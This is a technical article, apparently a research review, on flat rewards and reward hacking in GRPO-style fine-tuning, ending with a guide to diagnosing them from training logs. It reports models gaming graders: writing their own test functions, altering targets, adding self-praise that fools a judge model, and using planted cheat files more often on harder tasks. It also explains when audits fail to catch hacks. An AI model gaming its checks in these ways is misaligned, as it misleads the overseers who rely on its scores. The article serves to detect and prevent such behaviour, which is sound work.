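| Standardized with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
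| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Average of five reward models' weights (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Centred sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% |

The clipped reward probably failed because its limits follow the running mean, so its ceiling rises with the policy's scores. Rescaling between the minimum and maximum keeps the reward between 0 and 1 without levelling off, and it came within 4 points of PAR. Over one pass, the bound therefore mattered more than the curve's shape. During a second pass, the win rates for rescaling and WARM declined while PAR's stayed high.

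The raw reward was an unusually weak baseline. The KL coefficient in these runs was only 0.005, and in a separate test, raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improves a run's best checkpoint. It mainly makes good performance last longer, so the choice of when to stop training matters less.

They attribute this stability mostly to PPO's value model, which predicts very large rewards poorly. Their supporting theorem limits the variance of the discounted total reward to 1/(1 − γ)². With their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is one million, so the experiments are much stronger evidence than the theorem.

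PAR made less difference with GRPO, which has no value model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under the raw reward fell from about 68% to 52% late in training, while the win rate under PAR ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the final win rate was slightly higher under the raw reward (84%) than under PAR (81%).

Group normalization may also help explain the smaller effect. Four answers with raw scores of 4.0, 4.5, 5.0 and 5.5 above the reference receive sigmoid scores between 0.982 and 0.996. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.53, −0.20, 0.62 and 1.11, about as large as those from the raw scores. GRPO thus restores most of the differences that the ceiling was meant to suppress.

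## How flat rewards can lead to reward hacking

A flat reward usually stalls training, but it can also lead to reward hacking, because any small or accidental difference between the scores then determines the direction of the update. Normalization is one cause, because dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a trivial difference in score between about equally good answers produce advantages as large as those from a real difference in quality.

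Hacking can also start without normalization, on problems where every honest attempt fails. All the answers then have the same true reward, and only those that exploit a fault in the scoring procedure score above the rest. Removing the division does not help here, because the gap between the scores is already as wide as the scale allows.

### Illusory advantages in image generation

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how normalization affects text-to-image models. They trained FLUX.1-dev with a version of GRPO on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images per prompt. Reward models often give nearly identical scores to images made from the same prompt, but normalization still produces advantages of the usual size. The researchers call this an illusory advantage and argue that it does more damage when the scores are closer together.

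With the reward model UnifiedReward, scores rose steadily while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style. With HPSv2, scores also kept rising, but the images became heavily oversaturated and their quality collapsed around step 160. HPSv2 had the more tightly clustered scores and the earlier collapse, which fits the explanation. But the two reward models also have different biases, and normalization can only enlarge a reward model's existing preference for dark or saturated images.

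The proposed remedy, Pref-GRPO, replaces scores with win rates. A model that compares two images at a time judges every pair in the group, and the reward for image i is

w_i = (number of comparisons that image i wins) / (G − 1).

The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of how well the trained models followed 600 test prompts, and a separate aesthetic score that was not used in training.

| Training reward | Prompt following | Aesthetic score |
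|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 | 58.8 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 plus CLIP | 61.8 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward | 63.6 | 6.31 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model (Pref-GRPO) | 69.5 | 6.52 |

Wang and colleagues credit part of the gain to the larger variance of win rates, but GRPO divides that variance out. If the judge ranks eight images consistently, their win rates run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, and the best image gets an advantage of 1.53 whether it is far better than the others or only slightly better. Win rates do limit outliers, since with raw scores an image that scores slightly above seven tied ones would get an advantage of 2.65.

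The row with win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores shows the effect of changing the objective while keeping the same judge. This change made the dark style much less pronounced, but it accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points that Pref-GRPO gained over UnifiedReward. The rest came with the pairwise judge, which may order similar images more reliably. Pref-GRPO also tolerated some noise, scoring 67.9 when the researchers reversed 10% of the comparisons at random. The pairwise comparisons increased the time for computing rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per step with eight images per prompt, and from 5 to 22 seconds with sixteen.

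The evidence of hacking comes mostly from how the images look. The oversaturated HPSv2 model beat the starting model on all three quality measures that were independent of training, and the model trained on UnifiedReward improved on every overall measure despite its dark images. The study also did not include a run with the same scores but without the division, which would have tested the explanation directly. Later studies of language models made that comparison.

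### The Dark Room study

In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An attempt lasts up to 50 moves and earns 10 points for success and 0 for failure. Because this reward is sparse, Wang added a shaping reward based on the agent's predictions. Before each move, the agent predicts what it will observe next, and a rule scores the prediction's accuracy, Φ, from 0 to 1. The agent then earns λ times the change in Φ since the previous move, where λ is 0.1.

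Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success. The bonus resembles potential-based shaping, but that method's guarantee does not apply because Φ depends on the agent's predictions as well as the state of the game.

The small coefficient gives no protection in a group where every attempt fails. Suppose all the attempts get the same task reward C, and attempt i accumulates a total change s_i in prediction accuracy. Its reward is

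R_i = C + λs_i.

With s̄ and σ_s for the mean and standard deviation of the s_i, the normalized advantage is

A_i = (λs_i − λs̄) / (λσ_s) = (s_i − s̄) / σ_s.

The coefficient λ cancels, so a smaller λ gives the same advantages. But if one attempt in a group of four succeeds and earns 10 points, the standard deviation rises to about 4.3, and the largest possible difference in the bonus, 0.1, changes an advantage by only about 0.02.

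The cancellation is exact only if the bonus is the main source of variation. ALFWorld training also included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions and a constant of 0.000001 in the denominator. The penalty can't explain the later collapse, because the runs without the prediction reward had the same penalty and didn't collapse.

The software made the effect larger by normalizing the rewards of all the individual moves in a group together, up to 200 values for four attempts. As a result, the limit on each attempt's total reward did not keep the advantages small. In groups where every attempt failed, the advantages reached magnitudes of 5 to 9, compared with about 0.1 without the division step in the normalization.

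Wang tested coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 with the 4-billion-parameter model. The largest advantages were between 7.2 and 9.1 and showed no trend across the coefficients, and all three runs ended with success rates of 0% or 1%. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters also collapsed. The agents ended up predicting their next observation perfectly, using all 50 moves and never completing a task. The study's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that minimizes surprise would not stay in a dark room.

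The collapse reinforces itself. As the agent increasingly prefers predictable situations, it completes fewer tasks, so more groups contain only failures and the prediction reward determines more of the updates. Once every prediction is perfect, Φ stops changing and the bonus is zero too, so the flat rewards give the agent nothing to learn from. The success rate stayed at zero at all 11 later checkpoints, even though the division was removed 70 steps after the collapse.

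Removing the division from the start prevented the collapse. The table compares five runs of the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Task reward with | Success late in training | Success on 140 evaluation games |
|---|---|---|
| No addition | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Prediction reward | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Prediction reward, all-fail groups removed | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Prediction reward, no division | 51.6% | 52.9% |
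| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% | 57.9% |

The last two rows show that without the division, the prediction reward did no harm but also didn't help. Removing all-fail groups seems to be only a partial remedy based on measurements taken during training, but that run performed about as well as ordinary training on the larger set of evaluation games.

Other ways of calculating advantages support the same conclusion. The prediction reward also caused a collapse with GiGPO, another method that divides within groups, but not with PPO, RLOO or division by a batch-wide standard deviation. The collapse can happen even without all-fail groups, because it is enough for the task scores in a group to differ less than the shaping rewards do. On WebShop, a simulated shop that gives continuous scores, the prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0%, and removing the division brought it back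 to 59.4%.

### Which shaping rewards are dangerous

Wang derived a variance criterion from these runs. Under group normalization, a shaping reward is more dangerous the more it keeps varying between attempts while it accounts for most of the variation in a group. Its size and how often the agent receives it matter little.

Experiments with several other rewards tested the criterion. A reward for stated confidence soon stopped varying because the agent always claimed to be confident, and it did not cause a collapse. A reward for improvements in prediction accuracy was supposed to fade as the agent learned, but accuracy levelled off at 0.92, the reward kept varying, and the success rate fell to 28.1%. Random rewards with the same variance as the original bonus lowered success to 23.4% but did not cause a complete collapse, which suggests that complete collapse also requires the agent to be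 able to control the reward. A reward for recalling earlier observations kept varying too, yet the agent scored 44.3% on the evaluation games, the same as the average of three ordinary runs, so the criterion can give false alarms.

Applying the criterion in advance requires forecasting how the variance will change, which is hard, as the failed forecast for the accuracy reward shows. Wang therefore also proposed a warning rule based on measurements during training. The rule raises an alarm when the policy's entropy has fallen, its predictions are at least 95% accurate, and its attempts use at least 95% of the available moves. Wang chose the thresholds using four collapsed runs. In three other runs that collapsed, the alarm came 73, 53 and 13 steps before the collapse, and the rule gave at most one false alarm across eleven healthy runs.

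The rule's last condition partly measures failure itself, since an agent that uses all its moves has usually not finished the task. Three collapses are also too few to estimate how often the rule would miss one. The study registered its predictions before the runs finished, which makes the correct ones more convincing, and it reports the ones that failed. But most of its 74 training runs were not repeated with the same settings, all the comparisons used Qwen3 models, and the rule's thresholds are specific to this kind of reward.

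### Phantom advantages and the filter setting

Discarding groups in which every answer has the same result, as dynamic sampling does, would seem to prevent this problem. It does so only if the filter checks the right quantity. Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics problems from the dataset GSM8K with the reward

r = correctness − λ · min(length / 512, 1),

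where correctness is 0 or 1, length is in characters, and λ is 0.3. This reward always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one, because the worst correct answer scores 0.7 and the best wrong one scores no more than 0. But if five wrong answers have penalties of 0.06, 0.12, 0.18, 0.24 and 0.30, normalization gives the shortest an advantage of 1.41 and the longest −1.41. Yu calls these phantom advantages, since none of the five answers is any better than the others at the task.

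A filter that looks for identical shaped scores keeps this group, because the five scores differ. A filter that looks for identical outcomes removes it. The model started at about 71.5% accuracy, and after 40 steps the average over four runs was

- 8.0% with no filter
- 4.0% with a filter on the shaped score
- 75.4% with a filter on correctness.

Without the correctness filter, the final answers were only about 3 to 18 tokens long. While training was still healthy, the filter on the shaped score removed about 2 of the 32 groups in each batch, and the correctness filter removed 16 to 24.

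To check that the result did not depend on the experiment's own code, Yu repeated the comparison with an existing implementation of DAPO in the training software verl. The two runs differed only in the setting that selects which quantity the filter checks. Final accuracy was 16.0% when the filter checked the shaped score and 76.3% when it checked correctness. When filtering on the shaped score, the software always got enough groups from the first set of answers to fill the batch and never generated replacements, whereas filtering on correctness required more answers in 29 of the 40 steps. DAPO's own recipe filters on correctness, so the problem comes from combining a shaped reward with a different filter setting, which the software allows without giving an error.

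Yu then varied the shaping term, the method and the task. Each cell in the first row below is an average of four runs, and all other cells come from single runs.

| Setting | No filter | Filter on shaped score | Filter on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for length, λ = 0.3 | 8.0% | 4.0% | 75.4% |
| Penalty for length, λ = 0.1 | 5.5% | 3.3% | 76.4% |
| Penalty for length, λ = 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 73.6% |
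| Longest wrong answer scores best | 73.6% | 74.6% | 75.4% |
| Wrong answers score better in the right format | 74.5% | 73.6% | 76.9% |
| Penalty for length, no division | 71.8% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Harder problems (MATH), 7-billion-parameter model | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.7% |
| The same, no division | 67.5% | 63.9% | 66.5% |

Two of the shaping terms did no visible harm, even with the division and no filter. Yu's explanation is that a longer or better formatted wrong answer still contains a complete attempt at the problem, but a policy that learns to write very short answers loses the ability to work problems out. Forty steps are too few to show that these two terms would remain harmless in a longer run.

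The runs without division agree with the Dark Room study, and the contrasts are so large that ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain them. But the experiment does not show how much of the collapse came from all-wrong groups. The correctness filter removes all-correct groups too, and the length penalty favours the shortest answer in those just as strongly. Because the model starts out solving the task more than 70% of the time, many of the removed groups must have been all-correct.

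Both of these collapses differ from ordinary reward hacking because the total reward fell as well. In the Dark Room study, the agent exploited the shaping term rather than the whole proxy reward, giving up an average of about 5 points from completed tasks for a bonus of at most 0.1. Training can lower the reward it is meant to raise because normalization gives groups with tiny reward differences as much weight as mixed groups.

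### When only an exploit scores

Hacks that pass a test raise the whole proxy reward. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models in two settings where this happens. In LeetCode, a set of programming problems, the model can define its own test function, which the grader then runs. In Countdown-Code, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and it can cheat by changing the target in its own file.

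Countdown-Code gives 1.2 points for passing the test and 0.2 for a well-formed answer that fails. Suppose a group of eight answers contains four hacks that pass the test and four honest failures. None solves the problem, so the true reward is flat and its gradient estimate is zero. The proxy reward has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.53. Normalizing by these values gives each hack an advantage of +0.94 and each honest failure an advantage of −0.94.

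Training on this group reinforces only the hacks. Yet the group looks ideal by the usual measures, since half of its answers pass, which gives the highest variance possible with two-valued rewards. A filter that removes tied groups would keep it, and a method that gives more answers to high-variance prompts would select it. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would give advantages of +0.5 and −0.5, which still favour the hacks.

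A more thorough check can identify the hacks, but the size of the correction matters.

| | No thorough check | Hacks scored as failures | Hacks scored below failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a hack | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Reward for an honest failure | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Advantage of a hack | +0.94 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Advantage of an honest failure | −0.94 | 0 | +0.94 |

Scoring a hack as a failure is accurate, but it makes the group flat again, so the update does nothing to reduce hacking. Meanwhile, hacks that the check misses in other groups still become more likely. The lower score of −0.8 is as far below 0.2 as 1.2 is above it, so it exactly reverses the advantages in this group.

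The LeetCode runs started from a policy that hacked in about a quarter of its answers and lasted 40 steps. Without thorough checks, the hacking rate in the last ten steps was 53.4%. When Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passing answers at each step, the rate was 46.4% if they scored hacks as failures and 0.04% if they gave hacks the lower score. Even when they checked every passing answer, scoring hacks as failures left rates of 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% in three runs.

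They chose groups with few passing answers because a hack gains the most there. In a group of K answers of which k pass, each passing answer has an advantage of

√((K − 1)(K − k) / (Kk)).

With K = 16, this is 3.75 when one answer passes, 0.97 when eight pass and 0.25 when fifteen pass. With the lower score for hacks and a limit of a third of the passing answers, checking these groups first nearly eliminated hacking within about ten steps in all three LeetCode runs. Checking groups in random order left a hacking rate of 36% to 52%, even though it used almost twice as many checks.

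Group normalization can also weaken a correction that should work on average. One standard correction checks individual answers at random and enlarges the penalty for the hacks it catches to make up for those it misses. In Countdown-Code, where it checks 28% of passing answers, a caught hack scores −5.94. However, a normalized advantage in a group of eight cannot fall below about −2.5, so most of the extra penalty has no effect, and every other answer in the group, including any unchecked hack, looks better by comparison. In the example with four hacks, training still slightly reinforces the hacks on average.

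Suppressing the hacks does not teach the policy to solve the problems. On LeetCode, accuracy on new problems did not differ detectably between the runs with and without widespread hacking. On Countdown-Code, it was 5.3 points higher in the run that suppressed hacking, but that compares only two single runs. The experiments also began after hacking was common, used models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, and relied on a thorough check that made no mistakes.

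### Task difficulty and hacking

If hacking is the only way to score on problems the policy can't solve, harder tasks should lead to more hacking. Mei and colleagues' formula for separate logits shows why. Suppose a correct solution and a hack each earn 1 point, everything else earns 0, and the policy hacks 5% of the time.

| Chance of a correct solution | Push towards solving | Push towards hacking |
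|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| 1% | 0.0094 | 0.047 |

On the easier problem, training favours the correct solution over the hack by ten to one. On the harder problem, it favours the hack by five to one, and reinforces the hack twice as strongly as on the easier one.

The most direct evidence that difficulty affects reward hacking comes from tests of finished models. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted ways to cheat in text games, such as a hidden file with the solution, so that a program could detect each use. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Wordle, the Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle, each at five levels of difficulty. The hacking rate rose with difficulty for most combinations of model and game.

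Each combination had only ten attempts at each level, so a single measured rate can have a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The consistent direction across games is stronger evidence than any one rate. Explicitly forbidding hacks made them rarer but did not eliminate them. Telling the models that their existence depended on winning had little effect.

These results provide little evidence about flat rewards in training. The models' weights did not change during the games, so no advantage calculation could have caused the increase. A model may look for a shortcut because it has reasoned that it is losing, or because earlier training rewarded such behaviour on hard tasks. Roth and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

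Evidence from training is indirect. In the LeetCode runs, passing answers were more often hacks in groups where few answers passed. During the first five steps, 55% to 63% of checks in those groups found a hack, compared with 44% to 46% in randomly chosen groups. Yu found that a 7-billion-parameter model, which already solved 91% of the grade-school problems, had at most one all-wrong group in a batch of 32. On the harder MATH problems, the same model's accuracy fell to zero within 20 to 30 steps under the length penalty, but the two sets of problems differ in more than difficulty. A proper test would train one model on easier and harder versions of the same tasks, with the same exploit available in each.

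### Discounting unreliable advantages

Some methods try to identify unreliable advantages instead of removing the division for every group. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer in two ways and reduces the answer's influence if the training score is much higher than the second score. In its experiment on medical questions, an answer kept its full weight if the training score exceeded the second score by at most about 0.16. An excess of 0.2 reduced the weight to 0.49, and 0.3 reduced it to 0.07.

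The method applies these weights before it calculates the group's baseline. Suppose seven answers score 0, and an eighth, with a reliability of 0.1, gets a high score by mistake.

| Method | Advantage of the unreliable answer | Advantage of each other answer |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| GRPO, then multiply by reliability | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| Weighted mean and standard deviation | 0.84 | −0.12 |
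| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.1 | at most 0.014 in size |

Multiplying at the end leaves the other seven answers with the penalties that the mistaken score caused. Using a weighted mean and standard deviation still enlarges the mistake, because the weighted standard deviation is small. STAR-GRPO instead estimates the scale from the whole batch and multiplies the result by the group's average reliability, so a group whose scores are all doubtful has little effect.

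In the medical experiment, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on scores from GPT-4o-mini and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for the second score. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in training, judged the results. Its average score was 0.271 for GRPO and 0.317 for STAR-GRPO, although STAR-GRPO's training score was slightly lower. The gap between the training score and the independent score shrank from 0.294 with GRPO to 0.232 with STAR-GRPO, so most of it remained. Some of the improvement may come simply from the information in a second score. Tian and colleagues also prove that the method can't detect an error that both scorers share.

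Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, need only one reward model. They ask how far its final layer would have to change before an answer's advantage switched from positive to negative, or the reverse. That distance is

Δ = |A| / d,

where A is the mean-only advantage and d is the distance between the reward model's internal features for the answer and the group's average features. A small score difference between two answers that look very different to the reward model is therefore fragile, whereas the same difference between two similar answers is less so.

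SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, which moves it εd toward zero, or past zero if its size is less than εd. If ε is 0.02 and d is 10, an advantage of 0.5 shrinks to 0.3, but an advantage of 0.05 becomes −0.15. The method sets ε separately for each batch so that the advantages of a fixed share of answers, 40% in one set of runs, change sign. Because this standard is relative, the method keeps the sign of the other advantages even if the reward model is unreliable for the whole batch.

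Ono and colleagues used a larger model as a stand-in for human judgment. The table shows how often the larger model rated the policy's answer above a human-written one.

| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia-1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 72.0% |
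| Summaries, Qwen2.5-3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5-3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 50.8% |

Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, but it still made both instruction-following models worse. So removing the division prevents the collapses that tiny score differences cause, but it does not stop a policy from exploiting larger errors in a reward model.

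SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model was small or had little preference data. Ono and colleagues tuned every method using the same stand-in judge whose judgments appear in the table, which a developer without such a judge could not do. SignCert-PO still needs a KL penalty. With a coefficient of 0.01, it kept Pythia-1B's summaries from deteriorating, but with 0.001 their quality collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr. GRPO.

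## Telling a flat reward from reward hacking

A flat reward and a hacked one can both leave true performance no better than before, so a disappointing test score isn't enough to tell them apart. The history of the proxy reward helps, because it barely moves when the reward is flat but usually climbs while a hack spreads. After that climb, however, the proxy reward is level in both cases.

A proxy reward at its ceiling has three possible explanations. The policy may have mastered the task, its answers may be getting the top score while still having room to improve, or it may have fully learned a hack. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, describes a common example of a fully learned hack, in which the reward for correct formatting reaches 1.0 while accuracy stays at zero.

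Reward hacking also makes the reward flat once every answer uses the hack. If a feature adds 0.5 to an answer's score and appears in a share q of the answers to a prompt, it contributes 0.25 · q(1 − q) to the reward variance. That is about 0.005 when 2% of answers have the feature, 0.0625 when half do, and zero when all do. Measuring variance only at the end of a run therefore cannot distinguish a flat reward from reward hacking.

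### Patterns in the logs

The table shows what each problem typically looks like after some training. "Independent quality" means quality according to a measure that training does not use, such as human ratings or hidden tests. Each row describes a set of similar prompts, because a single run can contain both flat prompts and hacked ones.

| Problem | Proxy reward | Independent quality | Variance within prompts | KL from the starting model |
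|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat reward | Level, at any height | Level | Near zero from the start | Small |
| Saturated scale | Level at the top | Level, with room to improve | Falls to near zero | Levels off |
| Noise-chasing | Level or drifting | Level or slowly falling | Above zero, but about equal to the noise | Keeps growing |
| Hacking | Rises, then may level off | Level or falling | High while the hack spreads, near zero afterwards | Grows, sometimes only a little |
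| Real convergence | Rises, then levels off | Rises, then levels off | Falls to near zero | Grows, then levels off |
| Software fault | Often constant, or jumps suddenly | Unrelated to the proxy | Often exactly zero | Zero if updates fail, otherwise anything |

KL divergence is the default warning sign of reward hacking, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). KL divergence can show that a policy has hardly changed, but not whether a change is good or bad.

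A small KL does not rule out a hack either. If 5% of the starting model's answers contain a trick, a policy that always uses the trick and is otherwise unchanged has a KL of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0 per answer. For a 500-token answer, that is only 0.006 per token.

Several patterns remain ambiguous even with all four measurements. Saturation, real convergence and a completed hack differ mainly in the independent measure of quality, so they look alike if that measure also has a ceiling or shares the proxy's biases. A prompt on which every answer fails may be too hard, impossible, or wrongly scored. Noise-chasing is hard to distinguish from the first stage of a hack, when only a few answers use the exploit. Rising quality is not conclusive either, since even random rewards have raised some models' test scores.

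The proxy reward can also stay flat while quality falls. Verma trained a search agent on F1, a score for the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one. The reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma interprets this as the agent gaming the partial credit, but drift caused by noise could also produce these two curves.

### Measuring the reward

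Software faults are the easiest problem to rule out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises checking the environment before tuning any settings and checking the reward logs before changing the algorithm. For a language model, this means reading some answers next to their scores.

Verma gives an example from an evaluation of Qwen3. The model reached the 512-token limit before giving a final answer, so the scoring program took a number from the middle of its reasoning, which made the trained model look broken. With a longer limit, a strict rule for finding the answer, and reasoning mode switched off, the trained model scored 90.5%, against 89.5% for the starting model. The faulty scoring program had seemed to work because it found a number in almost every response.

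Once the scorer works, the next step is to sample many answers per prompt before training, at the temperature that training will use. If scores are roughly normal, the estimated standard deviation has a typical error of 27% with eight answers and about 9% with 64. Detecting rare successes takes more answers. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one success is only 47% in 64 attempts and 92% in 256.

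A plot of each prompt's reward standard deviation against its mean reward then separates several cases. For rewards between 0 and 1, a prompt with mean m cannot have a standard deviation above √(m(1 − m)), and prompts scored only 0 or 1 always lie on that curve. Nearly every answer scores badly on prompts at the bottom left and close to the maximum on prompts at the bottom right.

Prompts in the middle but far below the curve have compressed scores or very similar answers. A person can tell which by comparing pairs of answers to the same prompt. If the answers differ clearly in quality and the better one usually scores higher, the reward has good ranking accuracy but too little variance.

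Counting all-fail and all-pass groups separately is important when rewards are right-or-wrong. Verma describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on hard competition problems, with eight attempts at each. In about 70% of steps, every answer failed and both the reward and the loss were zero. Verma drafted a decision to stop the run, then noticed that the model was still learning from the remaining steps, which had a mean reward of 0.48.

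Verma's rule uses only the total share of tied groups. Under it, if most groups tie, the reward has stopped working and needs to change. If groups still vary while the average is near its ceiling, the model has learned what it can. The rule can misjudge a successful run, because at an average success rate of 95%, about the ceiling Verma reports for grade-school mathematics, at least 66% of groups of eight tie. Counting all-pass and all-fail groups separately would show that nearly all of these ties are all-pass.

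The complement of the tied share is the share of prompts with any variance, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE-RL*, define as

η_R = P(Var[R] > 0),

where the probability is over prompts and the variance is over the answers in a group. They plot it during training as the "effective gradient ratio". Their method raises it by splitting hard problems into sub-questions with checkable answers. A correct sub-answer earns credit only if all the earlier ones are correct too. This stage raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on four benchmarks to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary GRPO.

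η_R depends on the group size, so comparisons need to keep that fixed. It also counts every difference, however small. Adding a length penalty or random noise can push it to nearly 100%, and a group of four hacks and four honest failures counts as informative. Computing it for correctness alone as well as for the full reward exposes the first problem but not the second.

Rescoring the same answers gives an estimate of random noise. If single scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 across answers, and repeated scores of one answer have a standard deviation of 0.04, the part due to lasting differences between answers is

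√(0.05² − 0.04²) = 0.03.

More than half of the variance is then noise. This test misses a reward model's systematic errors. Rescoring an answer after changing an irrelevant feature, such as its layout, can reveal some of them.

When the reward R is a sum of terms, each term's share of the spread within a group is

share of term k = Cov(r_k, R) / Var(R).

The shares add up to 1. Under group normalization, averaging them over groups is more informative than calculating them from pooled variances. Suppose correctness has a variance of 0.25 in one group and zero in another, while an unrelated length term has a variance of 0.0001 in both. Length accounts for only 0.08% of the pooled variance but all of the variance in the second group, so its average share is about 50%, which is closer to its real influence on training.

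The last measurement is the size of the reward gradient for single prompts, without the KL term. A batch-wide gradient can look normal while many prompts contribute nothing. Sampling noise inflates the raw gradient size for one prompt. To correct for this, one can split the prompt's answers into two halves, estimate the gradient from each, and take the dot product. Noise in the two halves is independent, so with mean-only advantages the average of this product is proportional to the squared size of the true gradient. The measurement takes little enough compute to repeat on a few dozen fixed prompts every 50 steps or so. A large gradient shows that the reward is moving the policy, though possibly towards a hack.

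### What training libraries log

Entropy and answer length are poor substitutes for these measurements. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues found that reward variance had a rank correlation of −0.14 with entropy and 0.12 with length.

Common training libraries already record some of the metrics needed to tell the two apart. TRL, a widely used open-source library, logs the mean and standard deviation of each reward term, the entropy, and the share of samples in groups where every reward is the same, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation. That share counts all-correct and all-wrong groups together. TRL records KL only if training uses a KL penalty, which is off by default, so a default run lacks the data for the KL column in the table above.

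The TRL metric `reward_std` has changed meaning. It is now the standard deviation over the whole batch, but an older version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines it as the average standard deviation within groups. If every answer to one prompt scores 0.2 and every answer to another scores 0.8, the older metric is 0 and the newer one is about 0.3, although neither prompt provides any signal.

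For training image generators, verl-omni's *Training Metrics* page lists both the share of tied groups and the average spread within groups. It says that a fall in the average spread usually gives an earlier warning than the share of ties, and suggests that a share that stays above 0.5 indicates saturation or badly chosen difficulty. That threshold would flag many ordinary mathematics runs, where about half of all groups tie.

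RLinf's *Training Metrics* page for agents in simulators lists the maximum, mean and minimum advantage in the batch, but recommends the success rate as the most accurate measure of performance. After group normalization, the advantages don't show how large the original score differences were.

Some training code, such as that in a Thinking Machines tutorial, discards tied groups before the update. It has to count ties before discarding them, because every remaining group has some variance in its rewards.

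A loss of zero is not evidence of a flat reward. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, a user reports a loss that is always zero even though the rewards and the gradient are nonzero. This can happen because the advantages within a group average to zero. If all answers have equal weight and there is no KL term, the loss at the first update after sampling is minus that average, so it is zero even when its gradient is not.

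### A worked diagnosis

The following logs are invented but realistic. Two teams train models to write summaries, using Dr. GRPO, a KL coefficient β of 0.03 and a judge model that scores each summary from 0 to 1. In both runs, the proxy reward is stuck at 0.91 and quality is not improving. Both teams then check their logs from the start of training.

| Invented measurement | Run A, start | Run A, now | Run B, start | Run B, now |
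|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean proxy reward | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Human preference over the starting model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 36% |
| Typical standard deviation within a prompt | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
| Standard deviation when rescoring one summary | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| KL per summary | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Summaries that praise their own accuracy | 4% | 4% | 4% | 99.9% |

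The current proxy reward and its spread are the same in both runs. In run A, neither has changed since the start, and the policy has hardly moved. Rescoring noise is much smaller than the spread. If people also agree with the judge's order in 75% of pairs, then run A has a flat reward with some useful information.

In run B, the proxy rose while human preference fell, and nearly every summary now includes a sentence praising its own quality. If further tests show that adding such a sentence raises the judge's score by 0.3, then the policy has fully learned a reward hack, and that is why its rewards no longer vary.

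The exact solution for the best policy multiplies the relative probability of two answers by exp(score difference / β). To show what happens if the teams confuse the two problems, the table applies this factor to a typical difference of 0.02 in run A and to the bonus of 0.3 in run B, assuming that training restarts from the original model.

| Setting | Run A: factor favouring the better summary | Run B: share of self-praising summaries |
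|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 99.9% |
| KL penalty ten times stronger | 1.07 | 10% |
| Rewards ten times larger | 786 | almost 100% |

If the team in run A suspects hacking and strengthens the KL penalty, it removes most of what little incentive the reward provided. Wang and colleagues likewise note in *RAGEN-2* that when most prompts have low reward variance, even careful tuning of the KL penalty leaves the task gradient weak. A larger reward scale would help run A, but it would also amplify the judge's errors, so the team should keep measuring human preference.

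If the team in run B looks only at the current low variance and scales up the rewards, it will make the hack even more dominant. A stronger KL penalty would limit the damage, but the model would still praise itself more often than it did at the start. To fix the problem, the team would need to correct the judge and restart from a model that has not learned the hack.

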